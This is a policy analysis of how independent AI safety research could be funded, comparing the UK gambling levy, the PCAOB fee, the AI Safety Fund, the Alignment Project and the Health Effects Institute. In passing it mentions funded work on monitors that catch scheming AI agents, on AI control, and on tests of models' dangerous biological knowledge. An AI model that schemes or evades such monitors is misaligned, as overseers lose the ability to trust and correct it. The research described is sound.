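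Under the new system, companies pay a percentage of their previous year's gross gambling yield, which is the stakes they took minus the winnings they paid out. The law sets the percentage for each type of licence. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists 1.1% for most online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, 0.2% for bingo halls, and 0.1% for several smaller categories. An online company that takes £500 million in stakes and pays out £400 million in winnings has a yield of £100 million and owes £1.1 million. The government charges online companies a higher rate because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling, and because land-based businesses have higher operating costs.

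Using last year's figures avoids forecasts and refunds. The government first proposed to exempt companies with a yield below £500,000, but found that this would excuse about 80% of licence holders. It now exempts only those that would owe £10 or less.

Companies pay the Gambling Commission by 1 October each year. The first year raised just under £120 million. In *Gambling*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Ian Murray (2025) said about 83% came from online licences.

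Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's public research councils, which commissions the work. The Gambling Commission gets a small part, £2.8 million in 2026–27, for its own studies. According to Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, the research share for 2025–26 was £22.1 million. It has paid for a national research centre, 32 rapid evidence reviews, 19 partnerships and four policy fellowships.

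The gambling industry has no formal say in how the levy is spent. The culture secretary and the Treasury must consent to the spending, according to the UK government's *Gambling Levy Programme Board* (2025). The government will formally review the levy by 2030, including the split between research, prevention and treatment.

The government had little evidence for its revenue target. It based the target of £90 million to £100 million a year on the cost of similar services in other areas of health, and admitted that it could not yet work out how much was needed. When data showed that its proposed rates would raise only about £84 million, it increased them, and the levy then raised nearly a fifth more than £100 million in its first year. A target for an AI levy would also have little evidence behind it, because nobody has a good estimate of how much outside safety research is enough.

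New Zealand takes more account of harm by charging each gambling sector partly according to how many people seek help for problems with that type of gambling. A similar charge would be attractive for AI, but if it rose with the number of incidents a company reported, the company could pay less by reporting fewer. New Zealand reduces this problem by counting people who go to treatment services, which the gambling companies don't run.

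### Objections from both sides

In the government's consultation, 60% of public health and treatment organisations agreed with the proposed way of charging the levy, compared with 24% of industry respondents. Companies with several licences complained that they would pay twice. Health groups replied that those who cause harm should pay for it, and that lower rates for betting shops and casinos were unjustified.

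The criticism more relevant to a research fund came after the levy began. In June 2025 UKRI invited bids to run the research centre, worth an initial £10 million. Campaigners objected that some of its themes focused on what is wrong with individual gamblers, a subject the industry had always been comfortable with, and neglected gambling products and advertising. The call also listed industry among the bidders' possible outside partners. According to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025), UKRI revised the call's details seven times in under two months. UKRI said that it did not require work with gambling companies and would allow such work only when essential. It also said that the programme would study both individual and structural causes.

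Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, told the magazine that it is good practice to make researchers wait five years after taking industry money before they can get this kind of funding. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that this would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher in Britain, because almost all had received grants from GambleAware, a charity that relied on industry donations. Both may be right. A levy changes who pays from now on, but the old donors supported most of the people qualified to apply.

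A similar dispute followed over prevention funding. An opinion article, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), complained that officials had rejected newer, independent charities without explanation, while charities with healthy reserves from years of industry funding passed. Tupikova (2026), in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, reported that the health department had since added seven recipients, in November, for a total of 40.

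Critics on the industry's side see the opposite bias. The Racing Post's *Get ready for a tidal wave of junk science*, another opinion article, objects that the head of the new research centre, Heather Wardle, has called for society to stop treating betting as normal. Complaints from both sides show that compulsory payment leaves the choice of research questions as contested as before, though they don't prove that UKRI struck the right balance. Companies and campaigners now have to lobby the commissioner, or the ministers above it, instead of charities.

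### The fee behind the US audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its main income is a compulsory fee on public companies, brokers and dealers.

The gambling levy's rate is set first, and the amount raised depends on it. The PCAOB instead begins by drafting a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must approve. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the fee can't exceed the expenses the law allows the board to recover. The board then divides the companies' part of the bill among them in proportion to their stock market value. For 2026 that part is $280.3 million, so a company with 1% of the total value would pay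 about $2.8 million. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less generally pay nothing.

The PCAOB's fee is simple to collect because companies need clean audit opinions. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company with an overdue fee, apart from a few narrow exceptions. Payment of a levy on AI developers would need to be a condition for something they need just as much, such as eligibility for government contracts.

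No single company can weaken the PCAOB by leaving, but the government can weaken it by cutting its budget. *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the 2026 fee totals $306 million, 18.4% less than the year before, and that the budget fell by 9.4%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reported that the board expected to go from 864 staff to 817 by the end of the year. In 2025, CFO Dive quoted a warning that the SEC could weaken the board by rejecting its fee or forcing it to cut its budget.

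Critics of the PCAOB's spending also have a reasonable case, because companies that can't refuse to pay its fee have a strong claim to some outside control over how the money is spent. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax" and that the board must spend it responsibly, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). He had objected to board members' high salaries as early as 2007, and the new budget cut the board chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000. But whoever has that control can also use it to punish a regulator for doing its job, and it may be hard to tell from a budget whether a cut was meant to limit spending or to punish.

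The board also came close to abolition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill that would have given its work to the SEC and ended the fee. *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* (Flook, 2025) reports that the Senate's parliamentarian then ruled that this part of the bill would need 60 of 100 votes, which it had little chance of getting. The board's defenders pointed out in *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) that, by law, its fees are not public money and need no annual vote in Congress. But Congress can still repeal that law.

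### A 0.05% contribution from AI companies

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI development into a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators. They estimated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million, which fits a single company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They proposed it as an agreement among the companies, but a government could use the same formula for a levy.

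Spending has since grown a lot. The second column below uses the 2026 plans reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The last column shows what each company would pay if the fund instead set a budget of $100 million and divided it as the PCAOB does, but by capital spending rather than market value.

| Company | Planned spending | At 0.05% | Share of a $100 million budget |
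|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million | $29.7 million |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million | $27.7 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million | $23.0 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million | $19.6 million |
| Total | About $740 billion | About $370 million | $100 million |

The $370 million is the most these four companies would owe. Two of the spending figures are the top of a range. More importantly, the formula covers only spending on AI development, while the totals also include offices, networks, warehouses, and data centres that run finished products or serve cloud customers. The four would owe $92.5 million if a quarter of the spending counted and $37 million if a tenth did. The companies don't publish this breakdown, so someone would have to define AI development and check the figures they report.

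The formula also misses some important developers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so the data centres they use can appear in another company's capital spending. A formula based on capital spending alone would charge that company for models Anthropic or OpenAI developed.

Accounting choices can also change how much a company pays. Microsoft plans to assume that its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15. Its finance chief said this would move more of its future data centre leases into a category that doesn't count as capital spending, according to the Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026). If that cut Microsoft's capital spending figure by $20 billion, a 0.05% rate would cost the fund $10 million a year without any change in what Microsoft built. If the fund had a fixed budget, it would lose nothing, but Microsoft's competitors would pay about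 $2 million more between them, which would give them a reason to check its accounting.

Koivula and Tlaie liked the percentage because the fund would grow automatically with AI development. But if investment halved after a market crash, the money for evaluators would halve too, even though the models already in use would need as much testing as before. A fixed budget, reviewed every few years, seems better for evaluation because the administrator can estimate the amount of work in advance.

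Even $100 million a year could be hard to spend well at first. It is about ten times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total, and evaluators already struggle to find staff. A levy could start with a small budget that grows as more people enter the field.

### Voluntary or compulsory

Voluntary funding can start much sooner than a compulsory levy, which matters because AI systems change a great deal within a few years. A few companies can start a fund as soon as they agree on its terms. The British government had the power to charge a gambling levy from 2005 but didn't use it for 20 years. The levy began more than four years after ministers asked for evidence in December 2020, and voluntary groups in England had to wait until April 2026 for the first prevention grants.

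Compulsory funding is usually more stable, though less so than its supporters tend to suggest. The PCAOB lost 18.4% of its fee income in one year, a serious loss but less than half of what the hypothetical fund would lose if its 40% donor left. The bigger danger is that a single vote could end the whole system, whereas voluntary donors rarely all leave at once. Splitting the cost between government and industry, as the Health Effects Institute does for air pollution research in the United States, means that neither can withdraw all the money alone.

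A levy is more legitimate than voluntary contributions because companies can't present the payment as generosity or expect favours for it. It also solves the free-rider problem, at least within one country. But trust in the research will depend on who commissions it, and governments aren't always neutral. They buy AI systems, use them in their armed forces and want their own AI industries to succeed. A fund that supports research on any of these subjects would need protection from ministers as well as from companies.

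An AI levy would also face more competing proposals than a gambling levy does. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including charges on data centres, chips, company revenue and tokens. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would spend the money from a token tax on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Safety research would have to compete with much more popular causes for the same revenue, so a levy for it would need a legal guarantee of how the money is spent, like Britain's.

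A reasonable plan would be to start with voluntary money under binding pledges and seek a levy for routine evaluation, which needs a predictable income every year. AI companies could worry, though, that a later levy would penalise them for giving generously now. Britain first proposed a separate category in its gambling levy for the four largest operators, but dropped the idea after they objected that it would in effect penalise them for having volunteered to give more. A government could reassure AI companies by promising to deduct recent unconditional gifts to a shared fund from each company's first levy payments.

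## Letting the donors set the agenda

Voluntary donors can withdraw from a fund they dislike, so they often get the first say in what it is for. They announce its purpose at the launch. They, or staff who answer to them, then write the call for proposals, which names the priority topics and limits eligibility, grant size and project length. The donors have therefore fixed most of the agenda before they judge the applications or approve the people who do, partly through rules that look administrative. For example, a fund that pays only for one-year projects can't support a three-year study of how people come to rely on an AI system, however much the reviewers like it.

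### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, four philanthropic donors joined them: Eric Schmidt, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. At the launch, the donors chose the fund's main subject, new ways of evaluating models and of red-teaming them (attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do). According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund was also part of how the companies meant to keep a promise, made at the White House that year, to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Forum disclosed only a combined total of over $10 million, so outsiders can't work out how much came from companies.

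The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that builds no AI models, ran the fund, with an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grant-makers to support it. Meridian also planned to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies, according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). An outside organisation therefore handled the grants, but the donors had chosen the subject and company staff were among the advisers.

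In its first round, the fund approached researchers itself rather than holding an open competition, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains, and 12 recipients shared $4 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Nemesys Insights, a research firm, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon.

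The second round was open to anyone eligible. In late 2024 Meridian published calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, with grants of up to $600,000 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and $500,000 for agents. Projects could last up to a year. Applicants could read the grant agreement before they applied, and they could propose topics within the subject that were not on the published lists. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity request for proposals, *RFP* (2024), said that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders would not rule out a grant.

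### The Forum takes over

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, about five months after the last proposals came in and before anyone had announced the winners. The Frontier Model Forum took over management of the AI Safety Fund. The fund presented this as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match grants to emerging priorities.

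That connection is very close. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four work in policy or public affairs. Amazon and Meta have seats even though the Forum does not list either as a supporter of the fund, while the fund's philanthropic donors have none.

In November 2025 the Forum awarded just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The subjects were still those of the calls Meridian had published a year earlier. Apollo Research, for example, got money to build monitors that can catch an AI agent scheming without looking inside the model, and Morgan State University got money to compare how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Synthetic content seems to have dropped out. The AI Safety Fund's call on agents had a section on proving where AI-generated images,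 audio and text come from, and the Forum named synthetic content among the round's subjects, but none of the 11 project titles mentions it. The two calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity had aimed for eight to ten projects between them, so applicants might have expected more than 11 across all the subjects.

The plans for the rest of the money have changed more clearly. In 2024 the fund intended to hold more open calls in three broad areas: identifying risks, assessing methods for dealing with them, and putting those methods into practice. It asked researchers for their views on the agenda, and the Frontier Model Forum invited them to register for future rounds. Now the Forum plans to support only "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks, and its page about the fund mentions no open call.

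There is an innocent explanation for this. The Forum puts the whole fund at $12 million, and the two rounds used $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million before running costs. A broad open call for so little money would waste a lot of applicants' time.

The published record doesn't show whether the companies influenced the choice of the 11 projects. Meridian's reviewers may have ranked all the proposals before June 2025, in which case the Forum perhaps only signed the agreements. Or the Forum may have done most of the choosing. When it announced the winners, the Forum mentioned a rigorous review but didn't name the reviewers or say how much each project received. If Meridian did leave a ranking, the Forum could settle much of the question by publishing it, with applicants' names removed, next to the final list.

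### Other forms of donor control

The donors did more of the work themselves in the multi-agent safety call, which Google DeepMind and four partners announced in June 2026. The agenda grew out of three papers, each from a different donor: Google DeepMind, the British agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. It covers realistic test environments, the science of how networks of agents behave, the infrastructure agents use to identify and trust one another, and human oversight of large groups of agents. The donors consider the applications jointly. Grants run for one or two years and provide up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects. Companies can take part but can't lead a project, and researchers normally keep their intellectual property.

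OpenAI's Safety Fellowship has a single donor, so it isn't a pooled fund, but it shows how much control a donor can have. OpenAI (2026) named the priority areas, reviews the applications, pays the fellows and provides their mentors. The programme runs for just under five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, and each fellow should finish with a substantial product such as a paper or a dataset. A mentor can save a newcomer months of wasted effort, but one from the company can also discourage some projects without forbidding them.

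The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams. A programme with fixed dates and office space in Berkeley probably took much longer than a few hours to plan, so the timing is poor evidence about why OpenAI created it. A more serious concern is that outside grants could make cuts to internal safety work look less important than they are. The fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they can't replace an internal team.

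Humanity AI has no AI companies among its donors. The ten foundations that founded it work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Pollard reported in *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* that they began by coordinating their separate grants and planned to pool money the following year. The pool's first $8 million went to 12 organisations in May 2026, according to the Ford Foundation, one of the ten founders.

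The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* describes "aligned" grants that MacArthur made outside the pool to support the initiative. They included $2 million each for the AI Now Institute and the Brookings Institution, according to Almeida (2026), in *Ten Foundations Pledge $500M to Shape AI Around People, Not Profit*. MacArthur therefore gave more through its aligned grants than the whole pool did in its first grants. MacArthur was open about this, unlike the tobacco lawyers with their special projects, but anyone who wants to know how Humanity AI chooses its grants still has to ask several organisations.

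### The case for donor control

The best reason to give AI companies a say is probably that they know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, and may see a dangerous ability months before the public does. Since March 2025 the Forum's members have also had an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An administrator with access to that information could pay for research on a danger before most researchers have heard of it.

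In practice, the company-backed programmes have shared little of this advantage with the people they fund. The AI Safety Fund limited its first round, and its later calls on cybersecurity and agents, to deployed models. OpenAI's fellows have no access to the company's internal systems. At best, researchers get a list of topics from people who have seen the unreleased models. Company experts could provide the same list by serving on an advisory committee. Their knowledge is a good reason to ask them which questions matter, but a much weaker reason to let them remove questions from the list.

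Donors who control everything should also be able to move quickly, since they have nobody else to consult. The record on speed is mixed.

| Programme | Applications closed | Decisions | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | 20 and 31 January 2025 | November 2025 | Nine to ten months |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 3 May 2026 | By 25 July 2026 (planned) | 83 days at most |
| Multi-agent safety call | 8 August 2026 | Autumn 2026 (planned) | Up to about four months |

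Meridian's closure presumably explains some of the AI Safety Fund's delay. But the round took about a year from the opening of the first calls to the awards, while the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project named its first 60 grantees about seven months after its launch. Although a single company can clearly decide fast, a pool of companies with a small administrator has not been faster than a government with many partners.

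The claim that donors can follow a coherent strategy has more support. Schmidt Sciences and its partners put test environments first in the multi-agent call because the other three parts need them. For example, a method for detecting collusion among agents is hard to judge if every team tests its own method in a different simulation. The donors also encouraged teams that build environments to work with teams that will use them. A panel that scores each proposal separately could easily overlook the need for such collaboration. The AI Safety Fund has some continuity too. Its first grant to SecureBio paid for a test of how well models give advice about viruses, and its second is for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. But these strategies came from small groups of experts thinking about a whole field, and those experts don't have to be donors.

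Companies may give less, or nothing, without some control over how the money is spent. Suppose they would pay $10 million into a fund they direct but only $6 million into an independent one. Giving them control is then worthwhile if a dollar spent on their agenda does at least 60% as much good as a dollar spent on an independent agenda. Many sensible company-led programmes would pass that test. But the test assumes that research on one question can substitute for research on another. Questions the donors leave out get no money however large the fund becomes, so if one of them turns out to be the most important, the extra $4 million will not have helped answer it.

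Companies also seem willing to give with less control than this argument assumes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft support the Alignment Project, which a government runs. The AI Safety Fund gives the companies more power, yet its reported size has grown only from "over $10 million" in 2023 to $12 million in 2025. Another company might give only to a fund it directs, but these donors' behaviour is a reason to ask companies to accept independent terms before offering them control.

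### Shared blind spots

Adding donors to a fund doesn't get a question funded if none of them wants to ask it. The AI Safety Fund's rule about deployed models would probably have excluded the internal agents that METR studied at four companies in 2026. The rule is practical because every researcher can get access to a public model and other people can repeat the work. But it also means the fund has mostly paid for research on what customers might do with a model or what a released model might do by itself, and has paid for much less research on what happens inside the companies before release.

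Foundations can also leave gaps in a research agenda. Granted (2026), a company that sells grant-finding software, observed that Humanity AI's first recipients included no technical AI safety research groups. It saw this as a deliberate choice to focus on how AI affects society rather than on the dangers of the most advanced models. That is reasonable for one fund, but it shows that excluding companies changes which gaps an agenda has without removing them. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, the open call was meant to favour organisations led by the communities AI affects. But receiving a grant is different from having a vote on who gets one, and the donors decided to put these groups first.

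Some research has no obvious funder, even though each fund's exclusions are defensible. Suppose a university team wants to run experiments on whether a few companies with the best AI agents could come to dominate an online market. The multi-agent call excludes power concentration as a separate agenda. Humanity AI is concerned with power, but its open call excluded projects that are primarily research. The AI Safety Fund has no open call. OpenAI's list of priority areas is loose enough to allow the project, but the team would be studying the market power of AI companies with a mentor from one of them.

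### Topics that suit the donors' products

The multi-agent call asks researchers to test and strengthen the infrastructure that agents already use. It discourages attempts to replace that infrastructure, on the grounds that new systems have little chance against entrenched ones. Its example is A2A, an agent-to-agent communication protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. Two of the call's five donors, Google DeepMind and Google.org, are part of Google.

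Digital standards are hard to dislodge, so an independent board might well have made the same choice. The call also invites stress tests, which can embarrass a protocol's creator. But the donors have ruled out in advance the conclusion that the current infrastructure is unsafe enough to need replacing. A team could find evidence for that conclusion and then be unable to get money from this call to build the alternative.

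The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity tests raise a milder version of the same problem. AI companies need good tests for dangerous biological knowledge before they release a model, and the fund has paid outsiders to build them. The public also benefits, and regulators can use the virology test. But if a fund supplied only such tests, philanthropists would be helping to pay for work the companies need to do anyway.

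### Nobody to appeal to

Someone who thinks a fund left out a topic because it would hurt a donor needs a way to appeal, though a team that loses to a better proposal doesn't. When donors control the fund, that person can complain only to the donors. Applicants to the AI Safety Fund had a week to send questions about the biosecurity call and got written answers two weeks later. They could use this process to clarify the rules but not to challenge them. Since the handover, a complaint about the fund's management would go to the Forum, whose board is made up entirely of company employees.

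Humanity AI's foundations answer to their own trustees, so they aren't much easier to challenge. Critics of Britain's gambling research could at least complain to a public body and the ministers above it. A donor-led fund could cheaply offer something similar by appointing an outside reviewer who can't award grants but can investigate complaints about the agenda and publish the answers. Donors would still control the agenda, but they could no longer exercise that control in private.

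### Telling a well-run fund from a captured one

A fund's statement of independence is weak evidence, because a fund controlled by its donors can easily publish one too. Signs that such a fund would find hard to fake are more useful.

| Sign | In a well-run fund | In a captured fund |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded topics | Donors give reasons that outsiders can dispute | Donors give no reasons, or apply them only to awkward topics |
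| Judges | The fund names them and records any decision a donor changed | Nobody outside knows who chose |
| Awkward projects | Some grants could produce findings that hurt a particular donor | The rules permit criticism, but it never wins a grant |
| Delayed results | Independent experts decide, by a deadline | A donor decides, with no deadline |
| New administrator | Outsiders must approve the replacement | The donors' own staff take over |

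The multi-agent call does fairly well on exclusions, since the donors published a long list of them and gave reasons for most. The AI Safety Fund does badly on judges and on the change of administrator. Its grants include projects that could be awkward for donors, because a test of scheming or hacking ability might show that a donor's model is dangerous. But none of the second-round titles suggests a study of how a company behaves.

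The Forum has handled delayed results well in one case and badly in another. It and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, are funding an experiment in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results to determine whether and when they are released, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum has been less clear about the bacterial weapon prompts from the AI Safety Fund's first round. In June 2025 it said their release was awaiting a review of whether the information was too dangerous, and in December it used the same words. Caution makes sense for such material, but the Forum did not name the reviewers or give a deadline.

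The Forum's next few grants will provide more evidence. If they are as large as those in the second round, the remaining money will pay for about six. That is too few for the choice of topics alone to show bias, so the Forum would have to publish its reasons for each grant and the serious alternatives it turned down.

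## Sharing the agenda among donors, governments and researchers

AI companies have less power in the Alignment Project than in the AI Safety Fund, but it is harder to tell how the other participants share power. Staff at the British government's AI Security Institute wrote the agenda, outside experts advise on it, and each donor may have some say over the grants.

### How the Alignment Project grew

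The Project started on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its nine founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £15 million was a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (and Transformer's own main funder), put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

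By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three private funders had joined the Project, and its total funding had reached £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of that total and nearly half of the money added since the launch. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* warned when the Project launched that heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence. The announcements don't give figures for Anthropic or Microsoft, so outsiders can't work out how much of the money comes from AI companies.

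The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Under the published timetable, the institute had one week to sort them, or about 160 per working day. It shortlisted 101, roughly one in eight. After a second stage of review, 60 projects in eight countries received an average of about £450,000 each.

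The Project's money is only partly pooled. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* explains that applicants can't negotiate the institute's standard grant agreement, but that other funders may use different terms. Venture capital funds can invest in companies in return for shares. Four Canadian researchers were among the winners, and at least two of their projects are funded through a programme of the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta. So the £27 million is the combined budget of a coalition, and the British institute's rules don't necessarily bind partners spending their own money.

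### Who wrote the agenda

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) set out 11 research areas, from cryptography and game theory to AI control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to). Most of its authors worked at the institute. They deliberately chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated.

There is a good argument for having people outside the AI companies make that choice. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist and formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside companies tends to use a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because the companies concentrate on work that needs their own models and partly because of groupthink. He once thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged in the companies, and he now calls that a mistake. Irving was about to start an independent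 research group, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but he had also held senior jobs both in the companies and at the institute.

A small government team has its own preferences, though, and Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton together wrote four of the 11 sections. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that some topics got more detail because its staff or their collaborators had already worked on them. It told applicants not to treat this as a sign of importance and welcomed proposals on other topics. But a good proposal is much easier to write when the funder has already described the open problems and listed the earlier papers, so the extra detail probably still affected who applied.

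The published procedure gives donors and outside researchers no vote on this agenda. The Project therefore shares money and advice widely, but one government body keeps most of the formal power to decide which questions to fund. This protects the agenda from companies better than the AI Safety Fund's arrangement does, but stakeholders don't control it jointly.

### What backs OpenAI's promise

OpenAI promised in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift would not influence the selection process and would only allow the Project to fund more of the proposals it had already vetted. At the average grant size, the £5.6 million gift pays for about 12 projects. If the institute had already ranked the proposals, the gift would have let it fund those down to roughly the 60th on its list instead of the 48th, without changing the order.

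The timetable makes this plausible. Full proposals were due on 15 October 2025, and the institute planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November, three months before OpenAI announced its gift. But a large donor usually talks to a fund for some time before announcing a gift, and the institute may have notified applicants later than planned. Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer the gift, could give the institute some independence from OpenAI, though OpenAI didn't describe Renaissance Philanthropy's role in detail.

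OpenAI promised not to influence "the existing process", but under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, that process takes account of any scores donors give when final decisions are made. OpenAI could therefore arguably have scored proposals without breaking its promise, though there is no evidence that it did. The institute could settle the matter by publishing the date of its final ranking, any donor scores, and a list of which donor paid for which project.

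The promise also covers only a gift to one round. When the institute plans another, it will know that without OpenAI it would fund about 12 fewer projects. A published gift agreement that bars the donor from scoring would be much better protection than a sentence in an announcement.

### Advisers with other interests

The Project's seven advisers are all researchers. One of them, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and was also on OpenAI's board when the Project began, as Transformer reported. The government gave only his university post in its list of advisers and again in the February 2026 press release in which it welcomed OpenAI's money.

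Kolter became an adviser more than six months before OpenAI announced its gift, so the gift is unlikely to explain his appointment. He is also an expert on how AI systems fail, and a fund might reasonably want his advice whoever else he works with. But the AI Security Institute expects its advisers to guide the Project's "direction and research focus". If they discussed whether to study how well OpenAI's board oversees safety, Kolter would have a conflict of interest as a director of OpenAI, however honest he was. A simple remedy would be to list the directorship next to his name and require him to withdraw from any decision in which he has a conflict.

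Researchers can have conflicts of interest too. Yoshua Bengio, an adviser, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants, for an AI system designed to be safe because it explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Buck Shlegeris, another adviser, helped write the agenda's section on AI control, the specialty of Redwood Research, which he runs. Both are obvious people to ask about these subjects, and a fund that excluded everyone with something to gain would lose many of the people who know most. It makes more sense to let them propose questions but exclude them from decisions about their own organisations.

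The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but didn't explain what would happen if it found one. The government described the Project as "led by" the advisory board, but the published procedure leaves funding decisions to a separate selection board, whose members it doesn't name. The advisers may therefore have little influence over individual grants.

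### The missing second round

The institute gave no reason when it announced that a second round was unlikely in 2026, but several people who had built the Project were leaving. Irving wrote that he was moving back to California for family reasons. He and two colleagues from the institute's alignment team, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, then helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, and more of the team were due to follow. Neither the institute's notice nor Resolution's announcement connects these departures to the lack of a second round, though they may be related. A general shortage of money seems a less likely cause. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, although most of that could go to testing models.

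Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Resolution $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's budget. The people at Resolution who wrote much of the project's shared agenda now have far more money for their own agenda than the project has for the shared one.

The Project had 16 backers, but its continuity was not guaranteed because it depended on a single administrator. To survive the loss of its staff, a fund needs a board that can appoint a new administrator and open another round on its own authority.

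### The Health Effects Institute

American car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) solved a similar problem of trust by setting up the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit research funder, in 1980. Both needed to know how exhaust fumes affect health, but neither had much faith in research the other had paid for. The EPA and the vehicle industry have traditionally each paid about half of the institute's core budget. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The directors come mostly from science, law and public life, and do not serve as delegates of the sponsors.

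Two committees of scientists do the technical work. The Research Committee plans the programme after hearing from the sponsors and others, then chooses and oversees the studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in this work, examines each finished report, and the institute publishes the report with the committee's commentary whether or not the sponsors like the findings. People who chose a study and guided it for years will want it to have gone well, so someone else should judge it. At the Alignment Project, by contrast, the team that runs the Project also reviews the final reports on its grants.

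The institute faced its best-known test in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had found that people in cities with more fine particles in the air died sooner. In the Harvard Six Cities study, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. An American Cancer Society study of about half a million people found a difference of 17%. The EPA relied on both studies when it set strict new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

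Harvard agreed to let the Health Effects Institute organise an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared the data with the original records, reran the calculations and tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it reported differences of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the originals. It also found complications, such as a stronger effect among people with less education and a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide. The work made it much harder to claim that the studies were simply wrong, though the political fight over air pollution continued.

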